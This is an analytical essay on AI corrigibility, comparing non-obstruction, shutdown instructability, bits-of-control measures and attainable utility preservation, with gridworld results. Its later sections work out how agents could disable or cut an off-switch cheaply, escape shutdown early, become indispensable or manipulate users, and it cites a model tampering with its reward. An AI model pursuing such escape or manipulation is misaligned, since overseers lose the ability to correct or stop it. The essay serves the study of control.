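In 2020 Turner proposed to judge an AI by its effect on what people can achieve, whatever its intentions and whether or not it has an off switch. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves the human no worse able to achieve any of them. Formally, for every goal $P$ in the set,

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi_{AI}) \;\geq\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi_{AI})$$

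Here $\pi_{AI}$ is the AI's policy, and $\text{pol}(P)$ is the policy that the human would follow if their goal were $P$. The value $V$ is how well the human would then do, as judged by $P$. It is an attainable utility, as in AUP, but for the human rather than the AI.

Turner illustrates the definition with a small game. The human first decides whether to switch the AI on. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. Only the AI can provide pancakes.

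Suppose the human has one of three goals. A pancake lover values pancakes at 10, donuts at 4 and dogs at 0. A donut lover values donuts at 10, pancakes at 5 and dogs at 0. A dog lover values dogs at 10, donuts at 4 and pancakes at 0. The last column adds a move that Turner's game lacks, in which the AI offers all three outcomes and lets the human pick.

| Human's goal | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs | AI lets the human pick |
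|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Donuts | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Dogs | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

An AI that picks pancakes greatly helps the pancake lover but obstructs the other two. One that picks donuts obstructs only the dog lover. No fixed pick is safe for all three goals, because once the AI is on, the outcome no longer depends on what the human wants. The AI in the last column also has one fixed policy and doesn't know the human's goal, but it obstructs nobody because the human's own choice carries the information about the goal.

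Turner thinks that this is what people really want from corrigibility, and that letting humans correct the AI is a good way to get it. But an AI can have one property without the other. An AI that hurts one random person every day but never resists shutdown is corrigible, but nobody would want it. An AI may also do its damage before its principal has time to use a working off switch. Conversely, an AI that hid, replaced the little energy it used and later destroyed itself would obstruct nobody, even if no one could correct it.

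The definition covers manipulation without defining it. Suppose someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever colour they originally wanted. The AI has probably manipulated them, and has also obstructed every goal that involves shoes of another colour. If the AI gives honest advice, someone who wants red shoes can still buy them.

Turner attaches several conditions to non-obstruction. The set of goals must exclude silly ones such as "nobody ever switches on an AI", which every AI obstructs. The comparison should cover a limited period, perhaps a year. The "off" branch must be sensible, because if some other AI is about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first is technically non-obstructive. The result also depends on human ability, since a superintelligent human could stop an AI whose goal was to turn the world into paperclips, and so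 might lose little by switching it on. Real people don't have exact payoff functions, and nobody can compute $\text{pol}(P)$ for them. Turner therefore offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about control, not as a training objective.

Even as a way of thinking, the rule can be too strict. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want $P$ or $Q$, and are following a plan that is ideal for $Q$ but achieves only 40% of what is possible for $P$. An AI could show them a plan that is 99% as good for $Q$ and far better for $P$. Most people would want to hear about it, but if telling them led them to switch, the AI would reduce their attainable utility for $Q$ by 1% and break the rule. When a reader raised this problem, Turner agreed and suggested a margin, so that an AI need only preserve, say, 98% of the attainable utility for each goal. That solves this example, but nobody has derived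 how large the margin should be in general.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Non-obstruction describes an outcome but not what an agent must do to bring it about. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) breaks control over shutdown into conditions that can be checked separately. In its model, the AI makes a decision, the human then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the AI makes another decision. The human's request is $H$, where $H=0$ means "shut down". $S$ is 0 if the AI and all its subagents have stopped, and $U$ is the human's utility. A policy $\pi$ is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

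Obedience means that the agent stops if the human asks:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0\mid \text{do}(H=0))=1$$

$\text{do}(H=0)$ means setting the request to "shut down" by intervention, whatever the human would otherwise have said. The agent therefore has to obey a shutdown request even if it has arranged never to receive one. Because $S$ includes subagents, an agent that stops while its copies keep running has not obeyed.

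Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse, given what the human knows at the time:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid \text{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid \text{pa}^H] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$

Here $\text{pa}^H$ is the human's information and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility they would get if the system stopped. A human who always requests shutdown is vigilant but gets little benefit from the agent. With better information about what the agent will do, the human can stay vigilant while requesting shutdown less often. Vigilance is a condition on the human's behaviour, but the agent has to ensure it, for instance by not deceiving them.

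Caution means that stopping the agent would give the human an expected utility of at least zero, or $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\geq 0$, where zero is a neutral level. Without this condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, an agent might take over a city's power supply and run it badly. Letting it continue has a utility of −5, but stopping it would black out the hospitals, which has a utility of −50. A vigilant human would therefore never ask it to stop, and the agent would avoid shutdown without ever disobeying.

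Together, the conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is not negative. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good for the human as stopping, and caution ensures that the expected utility of stopping is not negative.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping users talking. Half of users enjoy the conversation. A user gets 1 from a conversation they enjoy, −1 from one they don't, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down. Users who aren't manipulated ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they aren't enjoying the conversation. If it manipulates them, unhappy users ask it to continue and happy ones ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt discuss the policies in the top and bottom rows below, and the middle rows follow from their equations.

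| Chatbot's policy | Happy user | Unhappy user | Average | Obedient? | Vigilant user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone, obey | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the user alone, never stop | 1 | −1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate, obey | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Yes | No |
| Manipulate, do the opposite of the request | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

Vigilance is included because of the chatbot that manipulates its users. It does everything they tell it to do, but they still end up worse off than if it didn't exist.

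The chatbot in the bottom row flips the request and then does the opposite of the flipped request, so each user gets exactly what the honest chatbot would have given them. It fails only the obedience condition. Surprisingly, its users count as vigilant, because the definition requires a request only when the agent would otherwise do something worse than stopping, and this agent never does.

Shutdown instructability covers most of Soares and colleagues' list. An obedient agent has to assist with shutdown, make sure the request takes effect and stop its subagents. The definition only partly covers manipulation. A cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats or lies to avoid a shutdown that the human needs, but it could still influence the human's mood, or their instructions about other matters, as long as it did enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt give the example of an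 agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Many people would say such an agent was taking control away from them, so the definition is weaker here than the ordinary idea of control.

Their definition also leaves out intentions, whereas Soares and colleagues forbid the *attempt* to manipulate. This makes their definition easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the agent. The definition applies to an agent and a human together, so the same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with one who has fallen asleep.

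### Why doing the right thing is not enough

After Turner proposed non-obstruction, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. Carey and Everitt turned this into a theorem. They consider changes to the human's utility function that also change how the human makes requests. A policy is non-obstructive if, after every such change in a given set, the human does at least as well as they would if the agent shut down.

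Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human stays vigilant in every situation where they were vigilant before.

One direction is easy. A human who remains vigilant after a change of mind still asks for shutdown when they need it, and the agent still complies, because obedience covers every request, whatever led to it. To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that falls short and construct a goal for which the loss from its failure outweighs its benefit, however rare the failure is. For example, suppose an agent ignores one request in a thousand and is otherwise worth 5 to its user. A user who would lose 10,000 if the agent ignored them has an expected loss of 10, so they would be better off if it shut down.

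This is why the definition requires obedience and vigilance with probability one, and it shows how much the theorem depends on allowing every possible goal. A designer who cared only about a limited set of realistic goals, as Turner's definition permits, could accept some rare lapses. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to miss the strict standard in some cases and leave open how close a method must come in practice.

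Caution does not appear in the theorem because Carey and Everitt compare the running agent with the same agent after shutdown, when it may already have changed the world. Turner compares the running agent with a world in which nobody switched it on. For the agent that took over the power supply, continuing is worth −5 and stopping is worth −50, so it does not obstruct the user under Carey and Everitt's comparison. If the city would have been at 0 without the agent, it does obstruct the user under Turner's.

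An agent can also stop at the right times without taking instructions. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if the agent stops whenever continuing would be worse for the human, whether or not anyone asks. With such a policy, nobody needs to supervise the agent constantly. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but so is the policy of the chatbot that manipulates and does the opposite.

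Now suppose the user stops caring about conversation and wants the chatbot to do as they say. Their requests stay the same, so the change preserves vigilance. The chatbot still does the opposite of each request. Carey and Everitt give the user's expected utility as −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down. Stopping whenever appropriate therefore does not imply non-obstruction. The chatbot served its users perfectly only because it knew what they wanted, and when that changed, they could not redirect it.

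The gap nearly closes under certain conditions. Suppose a cautious agent can reliably bring about its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and can never rule out that a human who requests shutdown is right. It can then be shutdown aligned only by keeping the human vigilant and obeying the requests it actually receives. An agent that is certain of its principal's wishes doesn't have this reason to obey.

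### Control measured in bits

Shutdown is the crudest correction. A principal who can only stop an AI has less control than one who can also redirect it, and Turner's third contribution is a measure of that difference. He calls it policy-modification corrigibility. It is the largest possible mutual information between the human's policy now and the AI's policy at a later time $n$:

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{H})}\; I\left(\pi^{H}_t;\,\pi^{AI}_n \,\middle|\, s_t,\pi^{AI}_t\right)$$

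$\Pi^H$ is the set of policies that the human can think of and follow, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on that set. Turner modelled the formula on empowerment, but here it measures the human's influence on the AI.

Suppose a switch can only stop the AI or leave it running. The human has two relevant policies, pressing the switch or leaving it alone, and the AI then either does nothing or keeps its old policy. If the human is equally likely to do either, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the AI's later policy. Learning the human's policy removes all of it, so the mutual information between the two policies is 1 bit, the most any distribution can give. If the human presses the switch 10% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.47 bits. The measure uses the maximum over all distributions, so a principal who rarely needs the switch still gets a score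 of 1.

If the AI disables the switch, it keeps running no matter what the human does, and the score falls to 0. If it ignores half of all presses at random, the score is about 0.32 bits. If the human could install any one of eight policies, the score would be $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

In Turner's example, a human and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue, and the human can reprogram the AI at a terminal. The AI gets the minimum corrigibility score if it disables the terminal at once or always forces one colour. It also loses corrigibility if it manipulates the human, which in this game means overriding their choice with some probability. Persuasion doesn't reduce corrigibility, because Turner assumes that the human could decide to ignore it. But he builds the distinction between persuasion and manipulation into the rules of the game, so the example doesn't show how to draw it in real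 conversations.

Turner acknowledges the measure's limits. It counts how many ways the human can change the AI, not whether the changes are the ones they asked for. An AI that ran when told to stop and stopped when told to run would score a full bit on the switch, even though it always disobeyed. The measure also ignores any harm or burden that comes with a correction, so an AI that killed its principal just before adopting the policy they had requested could score highly. Trivial settings count too, so ten independent two-way options that affect nothing important would add 10 bits, far more than a working off switch. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, since at zero bits nothing the principal can do changes the AI's later policy. Turner adds that the quantity is hard to measure and that it would be unsafe to have a smart AI optimize it.

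### Where the human enters, and where AUP leaves them out

All three formal measures require a description of the human, and AUP does not.

| Measure | What it compares | Description of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obstruction | The human's attainable utility with the AI on and off | The policy they would follow for each goal |
| Shutdown instructability | The human's utility with the agent running and stopped | When they would request shutdown, and what they value |
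| Policy-modification corrigibility | The AI's later policy under different human policies | The policies they are capable of following |
| AUP | The agent's attainable utility after acting and after doing nothing | None |

In AUP's Q-values, only the agent's policy varies. A principal who can use the off-switch is part of the transition function $T$, just like wind that blows over a vase. If the principal becomes less attentive or easier to mislead, the penalty changes only if this affects what the agent can achieve, which it may not.

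AUP could still succeed, because Turner's definition concerns what would happen to people if someone switched the AI on, and the AI does not have to represent those people to satisfy it. A calculator is non-obstructive for almost any ordinary goal and represents nobody. An evaluator needs a description of the human to check the result. An agent with no such description could still leave its principal in control, but only if limiting changes to its own options also limits the damage to the principal's options.

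Carey and Everitt expect AUP and the future-task method to make a limited contribution. They suggest that these methods could help with caution, because both favour actions with small or reversible effects and neither requires precise knowledge of what the human values. For vigilance, they suggest other tools: AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents that explain the consequences of what they propose, methods that remove the incentive to lie, and interpretability research that could detect lying.

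## The argument that preserved options lead an agent to accept shutdown

Turner and colleagues argued that AUP, besides limiting damage, gives an agent a reason to let people switch it off. This reason doesn't depend on a correct model of what people want, whereas Carey found that learned deference could fail when that model is wrong.

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Shutdown removes nearly all of the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals.
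2. If a shutdown is coming, escaping it therefore leaves the agent with much higher attainable utilities than doing nothing would.
3. The penalty counts increases in attainable utility as well as decreases.
4. The agent foresees the shutdown when it calculates the penalty.
5. The penalty for escaping outweighs the task reward that the agent would gain by escaping.
6. The trained system really does choose its actions by this objective.

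If all six are true, the agent lets the shutdown happen. It also has little reason to cause one, because that would be a large change in the other direction. For example, the agent that frightened its programmers raised the chance of a shutdown from 10% to 90%. If an auxiliary goal is worth 250 while the agent runs and 0 once it stops, this cuts the expected attainable utility from 225 to 25, a PENALTY of 200. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, and AUP would push in that direction.

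### The Correction gridworld

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested the argument in a gridworld called Correction, which has only about 19 possible states. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. It shuts down after two time steps unless it has disabled the off-switch by touching it. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal in time without disabling the switch, so it has to choose between finishing its task and accepting correction.

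Each AUP agent had the default settings: 30 random auxiliary goals, $\lambda = 0.67$ and $\gamma = 0.996$. Model-free AUP learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and compared each action with a single step of inaction. The other AUP agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, using the auxiliary Q-values that the model-free agent had learned. The relative reachability agent also planned nine steps ahead, and a standard agent learned the task with no penalty at all. The results on all five levels were:

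| Agent | Options (crate) | Damage (pacing human) | Correction (off-switch) | Offset (vase) | Interference (pallet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
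| Inaction AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Decrease-only AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

An agent passes Correction by leaving the switch alone, shutting down on schedule and earning no reward. An agent that never moved would also pass, so the result is informative only because the same agent, with the same settings, completed its task on the other four levels. Turner and colleagues describe what AUP encourages as "passivity", which seems the right word. Correction also has no principal, since a timer triggers the shutdown, and the planning agents' model of the grid includes that timer.

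Krakovna and colleagues ran the same level with their own code. With the inaction baseline, agents that penalized only decreases disabled the switch, while agents that penalized all differences did not. This was true for both attainable utility and relative reachability, which supports Turner and colleagues' guess that relative reachability would pass if it counted increases too.

The two studies disagree about the starting-state baseline. All of the starting-state agents that Krakovna and colleagues tested left the switch working, which they suggest is probably because disabling it is irreversible. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both studies, mentions this disagreement as the one exception to otherwise similar results. The second study had no results for the stepwise inaction baseline on this level, because its method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic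 environment. It therefore confirms that it matters whether the penalty covers increases, but it doesn't repeat the test of full AUP.

### Why the other agents disabled the switch

The standard agent disabled the switch because that was the only way to get its reward. Decrease-only AUP and relative reachability did the same because they penalize only losses, and escaping shutdown isn't a loss. The agent's attainable utility for a typical goal ends up at 0 if it does nothing and stays at about 250 if it disables the switch, so the decrease-only penalty is $\max(0-250,\,0)=0$. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that hides from the people who want to correct it. The decrease-only penalty for hiding would also be zero.

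Starting-state AUP does count increases in attainable utility, but it measures them from the wrong baseline. At the start of the episode, the agent can still disable the switch, so its attainable utilities are already high. Disabling the switch keeps them high, whereas shutdown reduces them to zero, so accepting shutdown counts as a bigger change than escaping it.

These failures show that the penalty must count increases in attainable utility and must measure them against a future in which the shutdown really happens. The argument also depends on shutdown lowering attainable utility for most auxiliary goals. In Correction this is true by construction, because every random goal gives rewards between 0 and 1 in each state, and an agent that is off collects nothing. Turner's thesis proves more generally that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids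 deactivation. He presents this as a reason to worry about intelligent agents, but it also supports the penalty, because if most goals require the agent to stay on, escaping shutdown will change the attainable utility of most auxiliary goals.

Whether the argument works depends largely on how the designers represent shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that their result for the off-switch did not carry over to another gridworld, in which an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They don't explain why. One likely reason is that a stuck agent keeps collecting the reward for its square. Suppose an auxiliary goal pays 1 a step on the best square and 0.5 on the square where the agent is stuck. With $\gamma = 0.996$, being free is worth about 250 and being stuck is worth about 125, so escaping raises the attainable utility by about 125, compared with about 250 if interruption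 ended the episode. For some goals, the agent may be stuck on the best square, so escaping would not change the attainable utility.

A real machine that has been switched off does not exactly match either grid, because it earns nothing while it is off but someone may switch it on again. If the penalty's model includes that possibility, a temporary shutdown removes less attainable utility than a permanent one, so the penalty for escaping it is smaller.

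### A shutdown two steps away

Model-free AUP counts increases and uses the stepwise baseline, yet it disables the switch because of the same delayed-effects problem that hid the broken vase. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is on. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch at step 1 or step 2.

With $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch at step 1 is worth

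$$Q(s_1,\text{disable})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=250$$

The published value of doing nothing at step 1 is

$$Q(s_1,\varnothing)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=249$$

The difference is 1, although the agent has gained 250 compared with being off. An agent that pursued the auxiliary goal from the next step onward would disable the switch at step 2, so the comparison is between disabling the switch now and disabling it one step later.

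Even the penalty of 1 seems too high. The value of 249 implies that the agent loses one step of reward by waiting. But under the stated rules it is on during step 1 whatever it does, and if it disables the switch at step 2, it never turns off. Both actions are then worth 250, and the penalty is zero. An earlier draft by Turner and colleagues does give the penalty as zero. The correct values under these rules are:

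| Comparison | Disable the switch | Do nothing | PENALTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, at step 1 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| One step, at step 2 | 250 | 1 | 249 |
| Rollouts, at step 1 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

The discrepancy hardly affects behaviour, since a PENALTY of 1 is only about 0.003 after scaling and weighting. But the corrected figures show more clearly that a one-step comparison penalizes an escape only if the agent waits until its last opportunity. An agent that escapes one step earlier incurs no penalty. Turner later gave a more realistic case, in which the designers will shut the agent down in five minutes and a one-step comparison gives it almost no penalty for preventing this.

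Rollouts solve the problem in Correction because they continue past shutdown. In the branch where the agent does nothing, it is off by the end and can no longer disable anything. Turner and colleagues found that the length of the rollouts didn't matter as long as they covered the relevant events. This is easy when shutdown comes at step 2. If it came at step 12, rollouts that stopped at step 9 would end with the agent still on in both branches, and the penalty would again be zero.

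The discounted comparison that Krakovna and colleagues use has no such cut-off. If a shutdown is $T$ steps away, escaping it incurs a fraction $\gamma^T$ of the full penalty. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the fraction is about 95% for a shutdown 12 steps away but under 2% for one 1,000 steps away. An agent that prepares its escape early enough therefore still incurs very little of the penalty.

All of these calculations assume that the simulation includes the shutdown. This is straightforward when a timer triggers the shutdown, but when a person decides, the agent has to forecast that decision.

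### When escaping is worth the penalty

An agent that foresees shutdown and is penalized for escaping will still escape if the task is valuable enough. The penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how valuable the task must be.

For model-free AUP, disabling the switch incurs almost no penalty, so the total is about the reward for finishing, $1-\lambda$. At the default weight this is 0.33, so the agent disables the switch and finishes. Turner and colleagues found that it left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. At such a weight, the agent has no incentive to finish, so it gains nothing from extra time. The high weight makes the agent useless for the task without giving it any particular reluctance to disable the switch.

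Full AUP penalizes the agent twice, once for disabling the switch and once for ending the episode. If SCALE is the one-step quantity in the formula, disabling the switch at step 1 incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$, and the agent's total return is roughly $1-2\lambda$, ignoring discounting and the small penalties for moving. At $\lambda = 0.67$ this is −0.34, less than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent accepts shutdown. By the same calculation, it would disable the switch at any $\lambda$ below about 0.5, or at 0.67 if the reward for reaching the goal were 2 instead of 1.

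Uncertainty about the shutdown doesn't change this balance. If the chance of shutdown is 10%, escaping is worth a tenth as much to the agent, but the penalty for escaping is also a tenth as large.

The balance is much worse when the reward continues for as long as the agent runs. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.996 earns 1 for every step it works and foresees a shutdown after five more steps. It collects about 5 if it accepts the shutdown, but 249 if it spends one step disabling the switch and then works indefinitely. The penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.67, and under the stepwise baseline it applies only once, because on later steps the agent stays on whether or not it acts.

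To make this agent accept shutdown, its designers would need a $\lambda$ of about 244. At that weight, the penalty for any action that changed the agent's attainable utilities by more than about 0.4% would exceed the reward for a step of work, so the agent could do only work that hardly affects its abilities. The inaction baseline would avoid this particular imbalance by repeating the penalty on every later step, since the agent stays off in the comparison world. But that baseline also led agents to put the vase back on the belt.

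A revision that Turner proposed in 2020 has a related difficulty. It penalizes an agent for becoming more able to earn its own task reward, and divides the increase by how much the agent would lose by wasting a step. This division makes the penalty about $\lambda$ for every step of the best plan before the last one, whether the agent is disabling the off-switch or crossing an empty square. In Correction, the revised agent resists shutdown only when $\lambda$ is at most 0.125. This seems like a large improvement on model-free AUP, but one would expect the same threshold if the plan included eight such steps. The agent accepts shutdown because progress on the task is heavily penalized, and disabling the off-switch is penalized no more than any other useful step.

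### Agents that don't gain power

Turner also has an argument that doesn't depend on any particular shutdown. In 2020 he proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that when the best way to pursue a misaligned goal is catastrophic for people, this is usually because it involves gaining power. By a catastrophe he means something that destroys people's ability to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would for people with almost any goals.

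The conjecture rests on two claims. One is that people who still control the future can probably achieve much of what they value in the long run, even after serious setbacks. The other is that, realistically, an AI has a reason to take control from people only if doing so helps it pursue its own goal. An agent that wants to make paperclips could have such a reason without hating anybody, because it needs resources that people are using and may need to prevent them from switching it off. If the conjecture is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power usually has no incentive to take it from its principal.

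AUP does limit power in this sense. Turner measures an agent's power, roughly, by its average attainable utility over many possible goals. For $n$ auxiliary goals, the average penalty is always at least as large as the change in the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right| \;\geq\; \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\Big)\right|$$

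If an action raises two attainable utilities from 10 and 6 to 16 and 12, the average penalty and the average increase in the agent's power both equal 6. The increase in power can't exceed the penalty, so an action with a small penalty can't greatly increase the agent's power, at least as measured by the auxiliary goals. An action with a large penalty might not increase its power at all, for example if it only swaps the two values.

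This argument also applies to an agent that accumulates money, copies itself or gets hold of a password, even if nobody plans to shut it down. It is less certain, though, because the conjecture describes only a tendency. Turner excludes agents that value harming people for its own sake, and he accepts that some other catastrophes don't involve power-seeking, such as an AI mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war. He also sets aside the combined effects of many AI systems that different people deploy.

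One reader objected that even if power-seeking is the usual reason misaligned goals lead to catastrophe, removing it might not prevent catastrophe, because other causes that had not mattered before could remain. By analogy, people who suddenly found themselves on the moon would die from lack of oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily live if they had it. This seems a fair objection to any inference from the conjecture alone. A designer would also need to show that the best plan without a power gain is harmless, and an agent searching for plans that avoid the penalty may find a harmful one.

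It is also unclear how often agents seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes the underlying idea as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and therefore pursue it. It is easier to prove that power is useful than that agents will pursue it. Turner proves results about optimal agents and extends them to a range of other decision procedures, but whether the results cover a particular trained system is an empirical question. If they don't, people have less to fear from power-seeking, and a penalty against it achieves less.

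The argument also assumes that the agent gains when the principal loses. Turner illustrates this with two agents, Ogre and Giant, that each want as much power as possible. Their reward functions are identical, but they compete because each could use the resources the other controls. When an AI and its principal compete in this way, limiting the AI's gains protects the principal. However, Turner notes that AUP doesn't necessarily stop an agent from manipulating people if it gains no power by doing so.

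### What a trained system learns from the penalty

Both arguments assume that the agent maximizes $R_{\text{AUP}}$. The planners in Correction do, because their program calculates the value of each plan and selects the best. Developers can't give a neural network an objective this directly. They use rewards to adjust the network until it behaves well in training, and it may have learned to do something else that earned the same rewards.

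In 2022 Turner warned against assuming that a trained system pursues its reward. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat the kinds of decisions that led to reward. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing trash and picking it up, but doesn't automatically make the robot pursue reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as earning reward.

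The same ambiguity affects an impact penalty. Suppose developers train a network on thousands of grids like Correction, and it loses 0.67 whenever it touches the off-switch. It could learn to avoid gaining abilities, or it could learn to avoid things that look like the switch. Both lessons produce the same behaviour in training. If a later grid has a door that leads out of range of the shutdown signal, a network that learned only about switches may walk through it, even though the correctly calculated penalty would be large, because the network doesn't calculate the penalty.

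A researcher who had co-written a paper on this kind of failure raised the problem for AUP in the discussion under *New paper*, a 2019 post announcing a different method for making agents accept correction. The researcher saw three difficulties with impact penalties: ensuring that the penalty misses nothing, balancing it against performance, and ensuring that a model trained with it always behaves accordingly. The researcher considered the last the hardest.

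Turner has since changed his mind about part of his warning. He had argued that a system early in training has learned nothing about reward and so is unlikely to make reward its main goal. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and he now thinks reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system whose main goal is reward. In an experiment he cites as evidence, Anthropic gradually encouraged a Claude model to tamper with its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A critic objects that even a simple training method can produce a network that learns to plan toward reward internally, so the choice of method is weak evidence about whether a system will pursue reward.

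The shutdown argument has a problem whether or not the trained network pursues reward. If it doesn't, it isn't guaranteed to avoid high-penalty actions in new situations. If it does, it has a reason to interfere with whatever calculates the penalty. The argument works best for an agent that cares about the penalty as its designers defined it, rather than the number the training program outputs, and adding a term to the reward isn't enough to produce such an agent.

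The SafeLife experiments are somewhat encouraging because the penalty changed how neural networks trained with a policy-gradient method behaved on randomly generated levels. But SafeLife tests side effects, and the agents learned to leave patterns of cells alone. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a trained network would generalize from a penalty to accepting shutdown.

Designers could instead keep the penalty outside the network and apply it to a finished agent. *New paper* favors this approach for its method because designers can prove properties of a separate layer. The researcher replied that a trained network may be too opaque for anyone to attach the layer correctly, that it could act dangerously before training ends, and that it might learn to disable the layer. The author answered that this layer also gives the agent an incentive to preserve it, but conceded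 that adding one to a neural network might be difficult or make the network perform much worse.

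## Cases where the agent's options are preserved and the principal's control is not

Suppose the problems with training don't arise, and an agent chooses its actions by calculating the AUP reward correctly. It may still take control away from its principal with little or no penalty, because an action that hardly changes the agent's own abilities can greatly change what the principal controls. The calculations below apply Turner and colleagues' formula to situations they didn't test.

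The agent's only auxiliary goal here is staying on, which keeps the arithmetic short. With $\gamma = 0.996$ and $\lambda = 0.67$ as before, that goal's attainable utility is 250 if the agent stays on and 0 if it is off. An overseer, who exercises control for the principal, will decide once whether to press an off-switch, and the rollouts continue past that decision. The measure of control is Turner's, in bits. A working switch gives the principal 1 bit, however rarely anyone presses it, and a switch that doesn't work gives 0.

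### A switch the overseer rarely needs

Suppose a warehouse robot believes that its overseer will press the switch with probability $p$. If the robot does nothing, its attainable utility is $250(1-p)$. If it disables the switch, its attainable utility is 250. The weighted penalty for disabling the switch is therefore

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{250-250(1-p)}{250(1-p)}=\lambda\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Chance of a press | Attainable utility if the robot does nothing | Attainable utility if it disables the switch | Weighted penalty | Control lost |
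|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 247.5 | 250 | 0.007 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 225 | 250 | 0.074 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 125 | 250 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 25 | 250 | 6.03 | 1 bit |

(SCALE here is the value of doing nothing at the end of the rollout. The one-step SCALE in the published formula would stay at 250 and make the penalty $\lambda p$, which is still about 0.007 in the top row but only 0.6 in the bottom one.)

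The penalty in the bottom row is about 900 times the one in the top row, but in both cases the principal loses the ability to stop the robot. The penalties differ because they depend on how much the robot expects the switch to limit it. The principal wants a switch mainly for unexpected situations, and the robot's forecast is a poor guide to how much the switch will matter in them.

A trivial benefit can outweigh a penalty of 0.007. Suppose the cable to the switch lies across the robot's shortest route, and driving over it would cut it. The robot loses 0.02 of its task reward by going round, as it did with the crate. It goes round if the chance of a press is 90%, but if the chance is 1% it cuts the cable to save time, even if staying on adds nothing to its task reward.

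Turner came close to this case in 2018, with an agent that put the chance of a shutdown at 0.1%. He accepted that the penalty for disabling the switch would be small, but his agent was already on the square it wanted and had no reason to disable anything. The human then unexpectedly got the switch ready. The agent became almost certain of a shutdown, the penalty rose nearly a thousandfold, and the agent let the human go ahead. In that example the penalty protects the switch very well just before a press, but much less well during the long period before that, when an agent with something to gain from disabling the switch could do so for a small penalty.

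A defender of AUP could object that these figures use the wrong probability. An attainable utility is what the agent could achieve by pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as it can. An overseer who almost never stops a robot that is moving boxes might well stop one that dropped them to pursue a random goal. If the overseer would stop 90% of such attempts, a robot with a working switch could attain only about 25 for the goal. Disabling the switch would raise this to 250, giving a weighted penalty of about 6.1, even though the overseer would interrupt the robot's normal work only 1% of the time. On this view, the penalty reflects everything the overseer might use the switch for.

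The objection fails because the best policy for almost any auxiliary goal starts by disabling the switch, before the overseer has seen anything odd. The robot's attainable utility is about 250 whether it does this now or one step later, apart from the 1% chance that the switch is pressed in between, so the penalty is again 0.007.

Guarding the switch doesn't help either. Suppose the overseer catches 60% of attempts to disable it. An attempt now is worth 100 to the robot and an attempt after waiting is worth 99, so the penalty is still about 0.007. The two effects cancel because the overseer would catch the real robot as often as the hypothetical one.

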